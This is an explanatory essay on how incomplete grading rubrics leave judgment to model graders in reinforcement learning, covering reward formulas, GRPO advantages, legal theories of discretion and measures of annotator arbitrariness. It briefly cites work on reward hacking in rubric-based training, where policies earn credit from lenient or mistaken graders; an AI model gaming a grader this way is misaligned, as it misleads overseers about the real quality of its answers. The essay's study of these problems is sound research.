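# What incomplete grading rubrics leave to the judgment of model graders

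## How a rubric becomes a reward, and what it leaves the grader to decide

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or a model writes to score a language model's responses to one prompt. A second language model, the grader, checks each response against the list. Its verdicts become the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model being trained, called the policy, produces responses and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports that suggest rubric-like criteria were used to train Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though those reports often describe the practice only in part.

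Reinforcement learning is simplest where a program can check the answer, for example by matching the final number in a maths problem or running tests on code. A program can't check the answer to a question about a medicine this way, because a good answer has to be accurate, cover what matters and do no harm, and many different texts would qualify. Developers had two older substitutes for an answer key. One is a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. It needs a great many comparisons and, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tends to overfit to surface features such as length and formatting. The other is to ask a grader for a single mark out of ten, which doesn't show why the grader chose that mark. A rubric splits quality into items that people can read and dispute, and an answer key is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion.

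Physicians wrote the roughly 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. Each criterion carries positive or negative points. Training needs more rubrics than experts can easily write, so models usually write them. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, working from a reference answer to each. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. In a smaller comparison on HealthBench prompts, policies trained on rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics and 32.0% for rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers. This result, from one benchmark and one base model, suggests that having an expert's answer to work from matters more than whether a person or a model writes the rubric.

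Neither kind of author can write down everything. One of the medical rubrics, for a patient with severe acidosis, requires a recommendation of "about 150 mEq" of sodium bicarbonate over four hours. The rubric doesn't define "about", so the grader has to decide whether 180 mEq is close enough.

### From verdicts to a number

An invented example will serve for the rest of the mechanics. A patient writes that her blood-pressure tablet makes her dizzy and asks whether she should stop taking it. The rubric has four criteria:

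- advises contacting the prescriber (+5)
- explains a risk of stopping suddenly (+3)
- is brief (+2)
- alarms the reader needlessly (−4)

The policy writes several responses to the prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and the grader judges each response on each criterion. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system that queries a separate grader once per criterion and receives a yes-or-no verdict with a short justification. Grading 16 responses on an average of 7.5 criteria takes 120 verdicts per prompt.

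A formula then turns the verdicts into one number. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The reward is the total weight of the desirable things the response does and the undesirable things it avoids, divided by the total of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. For the blood-pressure rubric, the divisor is 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14.

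| Response | Prescriber (+5) | Risk (+3) | Brief (+2) | Alarms (−4) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact the prescriber; risk explained in one calm sentence | yes | yes | yes | no | 14/14 |
| The same, but the grader withholds the first criterion | no | yes | yes | no | 9/14 |
| Contact the prescriber; risk explained at length | yes | yes | no | no | 12/14 |
| Contact the prescriber; nothing about the risk | yes | no | yes | no | 11/14 |
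| Only asks which tablet it is and when the dizziness comes | no | no | yes | no | 6/14 |

The last row looks odd because the single word "Hello" would also earn 6/14, for being brief and not alarming. Other versions of the formula set the zero point elsewhere. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) subtracts an offset from both the numerator and the denominator. On this rubric the offset would be the 4 points of the negative criterion, so "Hello" would fall to 2/10 and a perfect response would stay at 1. The responses rank in the same order either way.

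Gunjal and colleagues use the term explicit aggregation for combining separate verdicts on the rubric items with a fixed formula. Under implicit aggregation, the grader receives the whole rubric at once, with items labelled, for example, "Essential" or "Optional", and returns one overall mark. Implicit aggregation is attractive because nobody has to tune weights by hand. But the grader still has to weigh the items, and a mark of 7 out of 10 doesn't show how it did so. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with both methods.

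### Where the wording runs out

Suppose a response tells the patient to "ring the surgery before you change anything". This is a borderline case, because competent readers could disagree about whether it counts as contacting the prescriber. The prescriber probably works at the surgery, and the criterion is presumably meant to ensure that a clinician considers the tablet before the patient drops it. But the word in the criterion is "prescriber", and a hospital specialist may have prescribed the tablet, or the receptionist may book the patient in with a nurse. Expert graders face the same problem. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners gave one answer 1, 7 and 8 because they interpreted the omission of a section number differently. The word "needlessly" in the fourth criterion is at least as loose, since a sentence about strokes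 is frightening but may also be what the patient needs to hear.

Criteria can also conflict, even when every word in them is clear. One sentence is sometimes enough to explain the risk, but when the danger depends on the kind of tablet, an honest explanation can take a paragraph. The response must then either be brief or explain the risk. The third and fourth rows of the table show these two responses. The weights put the longer one ahead, 12 to 11, and without them the four criteria would not rank the two.

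Some responses are of a kind the rubric's writer did not anticipate. A doctor might well begin by asking, "Which tablet is it, and do you mostly feel dizzy when you stand up?" But the rubric was written with answers in mind, and on a literal reading the question scores only 6/14. Explicit aggregation gives the grader little room to change this, because a question about timing does not advise contacting anybody and so does not meet the first criterion. A grader that gives one overall mark has far more room, since it could treat the question as a failure to answer or as the best opening available. The rubric leaves open whether its criteria were ever meant for such a response. In practice the two difficulties can occur together. If a response asks the question and adds "your doctor can then look at the dose", it is again a borderline case for the first criterion.

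### What one disputed verdict does in training

With everything else satisfied, the dispute over "ring the surgery" moves the reward from 14/14 to 9/14. How much that matters depends on what the training algorithm does with rewards. The work discussed here mostly uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization. GRPO never uses a reward on its own. It takes the group of responses to one prompt and computes for each an advantage, its distance from the group's average in units of the group's spread:

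$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, within limits on how far one update can move the policy.

How a grader reads one word can determine whether a prompt produces any training signal. Suppose four responses in a group are all brief, calm and clear about the risk, but two tell the patient to contact the doctor who prescribed the tablet and two tell her to ring the surgery. A strict grader gives 14/14 to the first pair and 9/14 to the second. The mean is 11.5/14, the standard deviation is 2.5/14, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A lenient grader gives all four 14/14, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points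 out that a group whose responses all receive the same score contributes no gradient, however high the score is.

If all four responses said "ring the surgery" and the grader inconsistently credited only two of them, the advantages would again be +1 and −1. But the policy would then be learning from whatever incidental wording separated the two credited responses from the other two.

One might expect the weight of the disputed criterion to limit the damage. In these even splits it does not. Had the four responses differed only in a verdict on brevity, worth 2 points, the gap in reward would have shrunk from 5/14 to 2/14, the standard deviation would have shrunk with it, and the advantages would still have been +1 and −1. The divisor of 14 drops out in the same way, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proves for rubric rewards under GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the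 division by the standard deviation for giving some questions more influence on training than others. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, keeps only the distance from the mean. In the example that leaves about ±0.18 for the prescriber dispute and ±0.07 for brevity, so the weights count again, but the signs do not change. (The tidy ±1 also assumes the formula for the standard deviation found in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of responses; dividing by one fewer gives ±0.87.)

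In real groups, which are messier, a disputed verdict can reverse signals as well as add one. Suppose one response says "ring the surgery" and explains the risk at length, while three others name the prescriber, stay brief and leave the risk out. Those three earn 11/14 each. If the grader accepts "surgery", the long response earns 12/14, and its advantage is +1.73 against −0.58 for each of the others. If the grader rejects it, the long response earns 7/14 and the signs reverse, to −1.73 for the long response and +0.58 for each of the others. Because the algorithm reinforces whole responses, the verdict on the word "surgery" also pushes the policy towards or away from explaining the risk. Fan and Yoon report that, in groups recorded during training, correcting one wrongly awarded criterion could likewise flip the sign of a response's advantage.

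How often should one expect this? *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives an estimate for the case where the grader's mistakes are random, independent and normally distributed. For a response one standard deviation from the group's mean, the probability that its advantage gets the right sign is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $G$ is the size of the group and SNR compares the real spread in quality with the spread of the grader's mistakes. In a group of four with the two spreads equal, $P$ comes to about 0.88, so roughly one such response in eight gets pushed the wrong way. Independent mistakes at least tend to cancel over thousands of prompts. A settled habit of reading "prescriber" narrowly does not cancel. It pushes the same way every time the question comes up, and the formula does not cover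 it.

### Error and discretion

If a response never mentions a doctor, a surgery or any other clinician, and the grader still credits it with advising contact with the prescriber, that is grader error, because the verdict contradicts the text of the criterion. Grading "Ring the surgery" takes discretion, because the text permits both verdicts and the grader has to pick one.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose a way to measure the distinction. They separate human raters' lapses of attention from real differences in how raters interpret an item, and they suggest letting raters tick every verdict they find reasonable. A careful reader would probably tick both "yes" and "no" for "ring the surgery". If the same reader had to choose one and ticked "yes", the record would look just like that of an item with one right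 answer. Graders in training nearly always have to choose one verdict.

An example from Fan and Yoon shows that a criterion's wording can determine whether a grader's verdict is an error. Someone who has had a stent fitted asks how often to go for checkups, and whether the answer depends on where one lives. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient is. The response only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader wrongly awards the credit. Fan and Yoon also consider a looser wording, "considers the patient's location", which would make the same verdict defensible. They call both cases Vacuous Credit, meaning credit for something the response does not contain. The distinction matters here because a more careful grader would avoid the first, whereas the remedy for the second is to change the criterion.

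The two are not always easy to tell apart. Mahmoud and colleagues count a verdict as a failure of the training grader when three stronger graders unanimously reject it, and one of their main categories of failure is treating implicit content as if the response had stated it. For example, "Speak to whoever looks after your blood pressure" implies the prescriber without using the word. If all three stronger graders refuse credit for that, they may be catching a mistake, or they may share a stricter way of reading. Mahmoud and colleagues call their panel a stronger reference, not ground truth, and that caution seems right. A more capable grader should make fewer errors and may also guess better at what a criterion's writer intended, but it cannot recover a decision the writer never made.

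### Weights, and who sets them

Unlike borderline cases, conflicts between criteria can be settled in advance with numerical weights. If a rubric gives +3 for explaining the risk and +2 for brevity, a grader under explicit aggregation never has to compare the two. It reports what the response does, and the score is calculated from the weights. Whoever set the weights has already chosen between the criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) accordingly assigns the criteria, the scales and the permissible trade-offs to the stakeholders, and counts even equal weighting as an added premise.

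Weighting all criteria equally is also a choice, and it can change which response scores higher. In the blood-pressure example, one response might explain the risk briefly but never mention the prescriber, while another sends the patient to the prescriber at some length but leaves out the risk. Under the weights above, both score 9/14. Under equal weights, the first scores higher because it meets three criteria and the second meets two. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) objects more generally that uniform weighting lets several minor criteria together outweigh an essential one, and lets overlapping criteria count the same quality twice.

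The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues show how easily such a choice can go unnoticed. Their instructions to the rubric-writing model gave essential facts a weight of 5 and common pitfalls a weight of −1 or −2, so a pitfall counted at most two fifths as much as an essential fact. For the training runs with explicit aggregation, they replaced these weights with one fixed value per label: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. This made a pitfall count nearly as much as an essential fact. The same instructions describe a response that lacks an essential fact as invalid, but a weighted sum only lowers its reward. On the acidosis rubric, a response that omits the recommended dose and satisfies everything else still gets about 81% of the reward. These settings are judgments about what a good medical answer is, though there may be good reasons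 for each. Shan and Shao warn that choices of aggregation can conceal whose values dominate.

When the weights are missing or aggregation is implicit, the grader has to resolve the conflict itself. Labels help a little. If explaining the risk is "Essential" and brevity is "Optional", the labels show that the explanation matters more, but not how much rambling it can make up for. If both are "Important", the grader has to decide how much each counts against the other, and it may decide differently for the next response.

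## Discretion in legal theory and in published grader instructions

Judges regularly face cases that a written rule does not settle, and legal philosophers disagree about what a judge does then. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, supplied the debate's best-known example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, because people could not communicate with it otherwise, and that a penumbra of debatable cases surrounds the core. Examining the roller skates more closely doesn't settle whether the word applies to them, and neither does logic, so someone has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

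The criterion "advises contacting the prescriber" also has a core, which includes "call the doctor who prescribed the tablet", and a penumbra, which includes "ring the surgery".

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his later book *The Concept of Law*, Hart gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove this problem, which he called open texture. People who write rules don't know every combination of facts that will arise, and they haven't decided what they want in cases they haven't thought of. Whoever banned vehicles chose quiet over cars, but never chose between quiet and a child's electric toy car. Similarly, whoever wrote the blood-pressure rubric preferred short answers to long ones, but never compared a short answer with a good question.

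"Open texture" covers both ambiguity and vagueness, which need different remedies. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call a word ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague word, like "tall", has one meaning with no sharp boundary. In the blood-pressure rubric, "brief" is only vague, but "needlessly" is ambiguous because it could mean either that the risk isn't real or that the response describes a real risk more frighteningly than it has to.

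A definition can remove ambiguity, and a word limit would remove the vagueness of "brief". If the rubric's author defines "brief" as at most 80 words, the grader has nothing left to decide, but a response of 85 words loses the credit even if its last five words are "Call 999 if you faint". Hart called this approach formalism and objected that it decides future cases blindly. He did not expect much more from canons of interpretation, the general rules that lawyers use for reading statutes, because although canons reduce uncertainty, they also consist of general words that need interpreting. Researchers have since tried such canons on language models.

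Lawmakers don't always try to settle questions in advance. On Hart's account, a rule against killing works because few circumstances change how people regard a killing, and the law can list the exceptions. For carelessness, the precautions worth taking vary so much from case to case that the law requires only "reasonable care", and a defendant may learn from the court afterwards what that meant. Lawyers call the first kind of provision a rule and the second a standard, and a rubric can contain both. "Tells the patient to double the dose" works as a rule, while "alarms the reader needlessly" is a standard, and the policy learns what the standard requires only through the rewards. Hart also described a middle course, in which the legislature sets a standard such as a "fair rate" and an administrative body that knows the industry turns it into specific rules. A grader applying a standard has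 to do the work of both that body and the court, usually without publishing any rule.

Even the core may be less settled than Hart supposed. Schauer, in the *New York University Law Review*, recounts Lon Fuller's objection, which uses the example of a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet it is hard to believe the rule was meant to exclude it. Rubrics have the same weakness. "Contact your prescriber and ask for double the dose" plainly advises contacting the prescriber, so a grader that withholds the credit makes an error by the criterion's text. Someone who agrees with Fuller would answer that the grader understood the criterion better than a literal reader would. An explicit penalty for dangerous advice avoids the dispute, if the rubric's author thinks to include one.

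Economists study a related problem, that of incomplete contracts. No contract covers everything that may happen, but law and custom supply missing terms. A contract to paint a house need not forbid painting the windows shut, because a court can treat that prohibition as implied. A reward resembles such a contract because its designer cannot list beforehand all the behaviour it is meant to reward. In rubric training the grader supplies the missing terms, so much depends on whether it fills them in as the rubric's author would have.

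### Whether principles fill the gap

Hart thought that a judge in the penumbra makes a choice, though not necessarily an arbitrary one. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) objected that the word "discretion" conflates several things. In one weak sense, officials have discretion when they cannot apply a standard mechanically and must use judgment. In a second weak sense, they have it when nobody can review or reverse their decision. In the strong sense, they have it when no standard set by the relevant authority binds them on the question. Dworkin accepted that judges have discretion in both weak senses but denied that they have it in the strong one.

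His reason was that legal principles still bind a judge after the rules run out. A rule either applies or doesn't, but principles have weight, and a judge must balance them against one another. On this view, a judge who balances them correctly has found what the law already required. In *The Model of Principles*, Christie (1968) rejected both this conclusion and the distinction between rules and principles that it depends on. In a later reply to his critics, Dworkin considered two ways to resist his argument and thought neither would succeed. A critic could try to show that judges who appeal to principles are only exercising discretion, or could look for an accepted test that identifies which principles count as law.

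Graders have discretion in the first weak sense. During training they usually have it in the second as well, because their verdicts go straight into the reward. Hart and Dworkin would disagree about whether graders have discretion in the strong sense when they judge "ring the surgery". A follower of Dworkin could argue that the criterion's purpose makes "met" the right verdict. A follower of Hart would say that "met" is a sensible verdict but that the grader still had to choose it. This disagreement affects how to interpret agreement among graders. If ten of them accept the phrase, they may have found the right answer, or they may have similar habits of reading.

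Dworkin's reply works less well for rubrics than for courts. A judge draws principles from a large body of statutes and earlier decisions that other people can cite, and a four-line rubric about a blood-pressure tablet supplies nothing comparable. Clinical guidelines might provide similar guidance for medical criteria, but it is harder to see what would provide it for a criterion such as "is engaging". Even a rich body of law may not determine a single answer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) points to an English case, *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, which Dworkin himself used to show that several resolutions could be consistent with precedent.

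### Counting what principles leave open

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, made the legal idea measurable. They studied annotators, both people and models, who choose the better of two responses, and asked how often a list of principles determines the choice. For each principle $c$, let $p_c$ be +1 if the second response follows the principle better, −1 if the first does, and 0 if the principle favours neither. Every pair then falls into one of three classes. The blood-pressure pairs in the table are illustrations, and the percentages are the shares that Buyl and colleagues found in two datasets.

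| Class | Condition | Blood-pressure pair | HH | PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | some $p_c \neq 0$, and no two principles disagree | a complete answer; the same answer without the prescriber | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict | $p_c\,p_{c'} = -1$ for some two principles | risk explained at length; a brief answer silent about the risk | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | $p_c = 0$ for every principle | two complete answers, one of which opens with a greeting | 33.0% | 47.4% |

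Buyl and colleagues tested 21 principles from *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project that gathered principles from users, on two datasets of people's choices between pairs of responses. HH is the harmlessness part of a dataset that the AI company Anthropic released, and PKU is a safety dataset from Peking University. GPT-4o judged every pair on each principle separately and could favour neither response. The principles left about 49% of the HH pairs and 61% of the PKU pairs undecided, mostly because none of them applied. Adding principles would leave fewer pairs uncovered but probably create more conflict between principles. Making the principles more specific could reduce conflict but leave more pairs uncovered.

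Four further measures describe what annotators do with this room. Write $p_a$ for the annotator's own choice, on the same scale. Arbitrariness is the probability that an annotator who states a preference goes against a consensus:

$$\mathrm{DA}(a) = \Pr\left(\exists c:\ p_a\,p_c = -1 \;\middle|\; \text{consensus},\ p_a \neq 0\right)$$

Supremacy is the probability that the annotator sides with principle $c$ when it conflicts with $c'$:

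$$\mathrm{PS}_{c>c'}(a) = \Pr\left(p_a\,p_c = 1 \;\middle|\; p_c\,p_{c'} = -1,\ p_a \neq 0\right)$$

The third measure turns these pairwise results into one priority weight $w_c$ per principle, much as chess ratings summarise who beats whom. With $f_{c,c'}$ for how often two principles conflict and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the weights maximise

$$\sum_{c,c'} f_{c,c'}\Big[\mathrm{PS}_{c>c'}\log\sigma(w_c-w_{c'}) + (1-\mathrm{PS}_{c>c'})\log\big(1-\sigma(w_c-w_{c'})\big)\Big]$$

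If there were only two principles and an annotator sided with the first in 30 of 40 conflicts, that principle's supremacy would be 0.75 and its weight would exceed the other's by ln 3, or about 1.1. Principles that always win or always lose get no finite weight and go to the top or bottom of the ranking.

The last measure, discrepancy, compares the rankings of two annotators. It is a normalised Kendall tau distance, which for $n$ principles without ties is

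$$\mathrm{DD}(a,a') = \frac{\text{pairs of principles that } a \text{ and } a' \text{ rank in opposite orders}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 0 and reversed rankings give 1. With 21 principles there are 210 pairs to compare.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy from people, HH | Discrepancy from people, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
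| Reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model (Mistral-7B) | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before reinforcement learning | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B before | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B after | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
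| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

"Arbitrariness" is a harsh name for the human annotators' figure of 28.9%. Neither dataset came with a complete list of guiding principles, and Buyl and colleagues chose these 21 themselves. Under their definition, a consensus can rest on one principle while the other twenty favour neither response, so an annotator could have a good reason for going against it. The consensus is also based on GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles, which is why GPT-4o almost never departs from it. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a single principle such as "reject cruelty" can take discretion. The measure therefore combines human lapses with GPT-4o's errors and its particular interpretation of the principles.

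The rankings also depend on GPT-4o, and some pairs of principles clashed only a handful of times, but they show a difference in priorities. On HH, people ranked rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty highest. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly put supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views at or near the top. A developer who gave one of these models an unweighted list of principles would probably have ended up with that ranking without choosing it. The two reward models, which Buyl and colleagues trained on people's choices, stayed much closer to people's ranking.

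Reinforcement learning against those reward models did not transfer the human ranking to the trained models. Discrepancy on HH went from 69.0% to 71.2% for Llama and from 39.1% to 43.9% for Mistral, changes well within the margin of error. However, Buyl and colleagues tested each trained model by showing it two finished responses and asking which was better. A model can learn to write differently without learning to judge differently, so the result is weak evidence about the responses these models would write.

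The three classes look somewhat different when applied to rubrics. Under explicit aggregation, the weights settle conflicts between criteria, and two responses with the same verdicts tie. The grader still has to interpret each criterion, a step for which Buyl and colleagues assume a perfect oracle. Their figures cover the room for trade-offs but not borderline verdicts. A grader that gives one overall mark keeps all the room for trade-offs, and it can also score two responses with the same verdicts differently for a reason that isn't in the rubric.

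### Decisions without reasons, authors or appeal

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model is given a term with several legitimate readings and returns only one. They grant that people and institutions do this all the time, and that a model often has to pick a reading to be useful. They object to the procedure. A court or a committee of doctors usually fixes the meaning of a word through traceable reasoning, under its own name, and other people can contest the result. A model's verdict normally lacks these safeguards, and developers can repeat it cheaply on an enormous scale.

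Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an American insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model about the word's ordinary meaning. The model's answer was yes for some prompts and no for others. Most critics of using models this way ask whether such answers are reliable, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues question the assumption that there was one correct answer. A judge would ordinarily compare the competing definitions, weigh the policy reasons for each and publish a justification that a later court could reject.

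They make the same argument about graders. However carefully a rubric defines its terms, the grader still has to decide borderline cases. Its verdict then appears to follow from the rubric, though it may rest on a value judgment.

They also discuss an experiment by He and colleagues, who gave a panel of models the rules in Anthropic's constitution, a list of principles for training its models. The panel disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues treat this disagreement as inconsistency and propose to reduce it by tightening the rules or constraining how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that reasonable people could differ. They add that unanimity might have been more troubling, since it would have hidden that anyone had made a choice. If that is right, a developer can't show that a criterion is clear just by showing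 that several graders agree on it.

The argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how often collapsing an ambiguous criterion to one reading does harm. Part of it concerns people who accept a fluent answer instead of thinking for themselves, but in training there may be nobody reading the grader's verdicts. The complaint about missing authorship is stronger there, because someone who later asks the trained policy about a blood-pressure tablet can't know that the meaning of "prescriber" was ever in doubt. Keeping the question open is also difficult, because the training algorithm needs a number. A grader could report that half of all reasonable readers would accept the response, but awarding half the credit on that basis would be another decision about how the criterion works.

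### How far the comparison with courts holds

Caputo compares language models to judges because a judge extends the pattern of earlier decisions to a new case, and a model extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt. But precedent also obliges judges to follow some decisions they disagree with, including those of higher courts, and later judges can draw on earlier judges' reasons. A grader that accepted "ring the surgery" a minute ago has no obligation to accept it again. Its training data influences its verdicts, but nobody can cite that data in a dispute or overrule it. Some graders write a short justification with each verdict, but these justifications would amount to precedent only if graders had to take account of them in later verdicts.

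Model graders also have no real hierarchy. A higher court can settle what a rule means for the courts below it, but a stronger grader has no such authority over the weaker one whose verdicts it reviews.

Courts also depend on losing parties, who have every reason to point out a bad decision. When a policy loses 5 points for writing "ring the surgery", no one appeals, and the training algorithm makes the policy less likely to write the phrase. The patients whom the phrase would have served well never hear about the verdict. Buyl and colleagues add that case law grows slowly enough for courts to correct it, whereas a deployed model can repeat one reading across millions of interactions. Training is on a similar scale, since one pass through the 20,000 medical prompts of Gunjal and colleagues takes about 2.4 million verdicts.

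A grader is much easier to examine than a judge in one respect, because anyone who can cover the cost can have it decide the same case a thousand times with no memory of its earlier decisions. If it accepts "ring the surgery" 600 times and rejects it 400 times, its verdicts on the phrase are unstable and a single verdict is close to a coin toss. A thousand identical verdicts are harder to interpret, because they could result from a rubric that settles the question or from the grader's own settled habit of reading.

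Rewording a model grader's instructions tests for more than repeating the same wording does, though an appeal court cannot test a trial judge this way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case back to the people who write the policy, on the theory that the text needs work.

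### Discretion granted in words and discretion left by silence

Some developers have openly given graders discretion. When Anthropic collected the HH comparisons, it decided to "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful, as Buyl and colleagues report. It hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as valuable as a smaller dataset checked more intensively. The annotators whose departures from GPT-4o's consensus make up the 28.9% were therefore using discretion that Anthropic had given them. OpenAI limited discretion by choosing who would exercise it, and agreement with its own researchers was one of its four criteria for selecting the people who labelled data. A developer who picks a grader because its verdicts match the developer's own limits discretion in much the same way.

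Other instructions leave the gap without mentioning it. According to Anthropic's early account of its constitution, which Buyl and colleagues also quote, the model draws one principle each time it compares two responses, rather than considering them all. When two principles favor different responses, the model doesn't weigh them against each other, because the principle it draws decides the comparison. If it draws both equally often, each will prevail in about half of these cases. The sampling therefore acts as a trade-off rule, although the account doesn't present it as one.

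OpenAI's rubric for grading political bias in ChatGPT is detailed but still leaves much to the grader's judgment. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe it, the grader has to flag such things as personal political expression, asymmetric coverage and invalidating the user's viewpoint, and then assign a bias score. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", "valid justification" and "appropriate coverage", and people with different politics disagree about what is legitimate, valid or appropriate. To judge whether a response about immigration has left out a legitimate viewpoint, for example, the grader first has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

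Telling annotators to use their own intuitions gives them no more guidance than saying nothing. But readers who see the instruction know that the annotators' opinions have entered the data and can ask who the annotators were. A bias score, by contrast, looks like a measurement, and readers have to go through the rubric word by word to find where the grader supplied an opinion.

General instructions to the grader can close some gaps in every rubric at once. For example, a response may advise contacting the prescriber but not explain how soon, when the criterion requires both. Or it may name only fainting, when the criterion asks for warning signs "such as fainting, chest pain or confusion". One sentence about criteria with several parts and another about lists of examples would settle how to grade these responses. Permission to abstain is just as easy to write. Buyl and colleagues told the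 models in their study that they could prefer neither response, and left those cases out of the calculation. A training grader with the same permission would also need a rule for how an abstention affects the reward. Even with all these instructions, the rubric's author would still have to decide whether the surgery counts as the prescriber, because that question is specific to one criterion.

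## Tests of graders when criteria conflict

A grader can judge every criterion correctly and still have no basis for deciding which of two responses is better. Pan and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Response B briefly recommends a single option. The rubric lists four criteria but gives no weights, so it is compatible with both weightings in the table.

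| Criterion | Met by | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives two ways to travel | A only | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Says something about cost | A only | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Recommends a single option | B only | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Stays within 12 words | B only | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under weighting 1, A scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B scores 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. Weighting 2 reverses the scores, and equal weights produce a tie. A grader that picks a winner must therefore have added something that the rubric doesn't specify.

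### When a rubric supports a winner

Pan and colleagues turn this observation into a test. Let $x_k$ be A's score minus B's score on criterion $k$, so that it is +1 where only A meets the criterion and −1 where only B does. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of weightings that the rubric allows, each made up of non-negative weights that add up to 1. A's lead under one weighting is $\sum_k w_k x_k$. Across all the allowed weightings, the lead falls in the interval

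$$\left[\;\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k,\;\; \max_{w\in\mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k\;\right]$$

The rubric supports A only if the whole interval is above zero, and B only if the whole interval is below zero. If $\mathcal{W}$ contains the two weightings in the table and everything between them, the lead runs from −0.40 to +0.40. The grader should then defer, that is, decline to name a winner because the rubric doesn't determine one.

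Ruling out some weightings can produce a winner but can never reverse one that the rubric already supports. Suppose the travel rubric's author adds that the first two criteria must each carry at least 0.30. Together they carry at least 0.60, so A leads by at least 0.20 under every remaining weighting. If the author requires only that every criterion have some weight, a response wins when it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, which economists call Pareto dominance. When each response is better on at least one criterion, the pair is a conflict and the grader should defer.

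A similar check works for rankings of more than two things. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) ranked four safety graders by a weighted sum of three penalties, then recomputed the ranking under 2,000 random weightings to see how much it depended on the weights. GPT-5.4-mini came first under essentially every weighting because it had the smallest penalty on all three measures, but second place depended on the weight given to one of the measures.

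Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a grader names a winner without stating the extra premise that the choice requires. A grader completes the rubric silently if it reports only that A is better, and openly if it also explains that cost matters more than brevity. The term describes only what the grader writes, not what happens inside the model.

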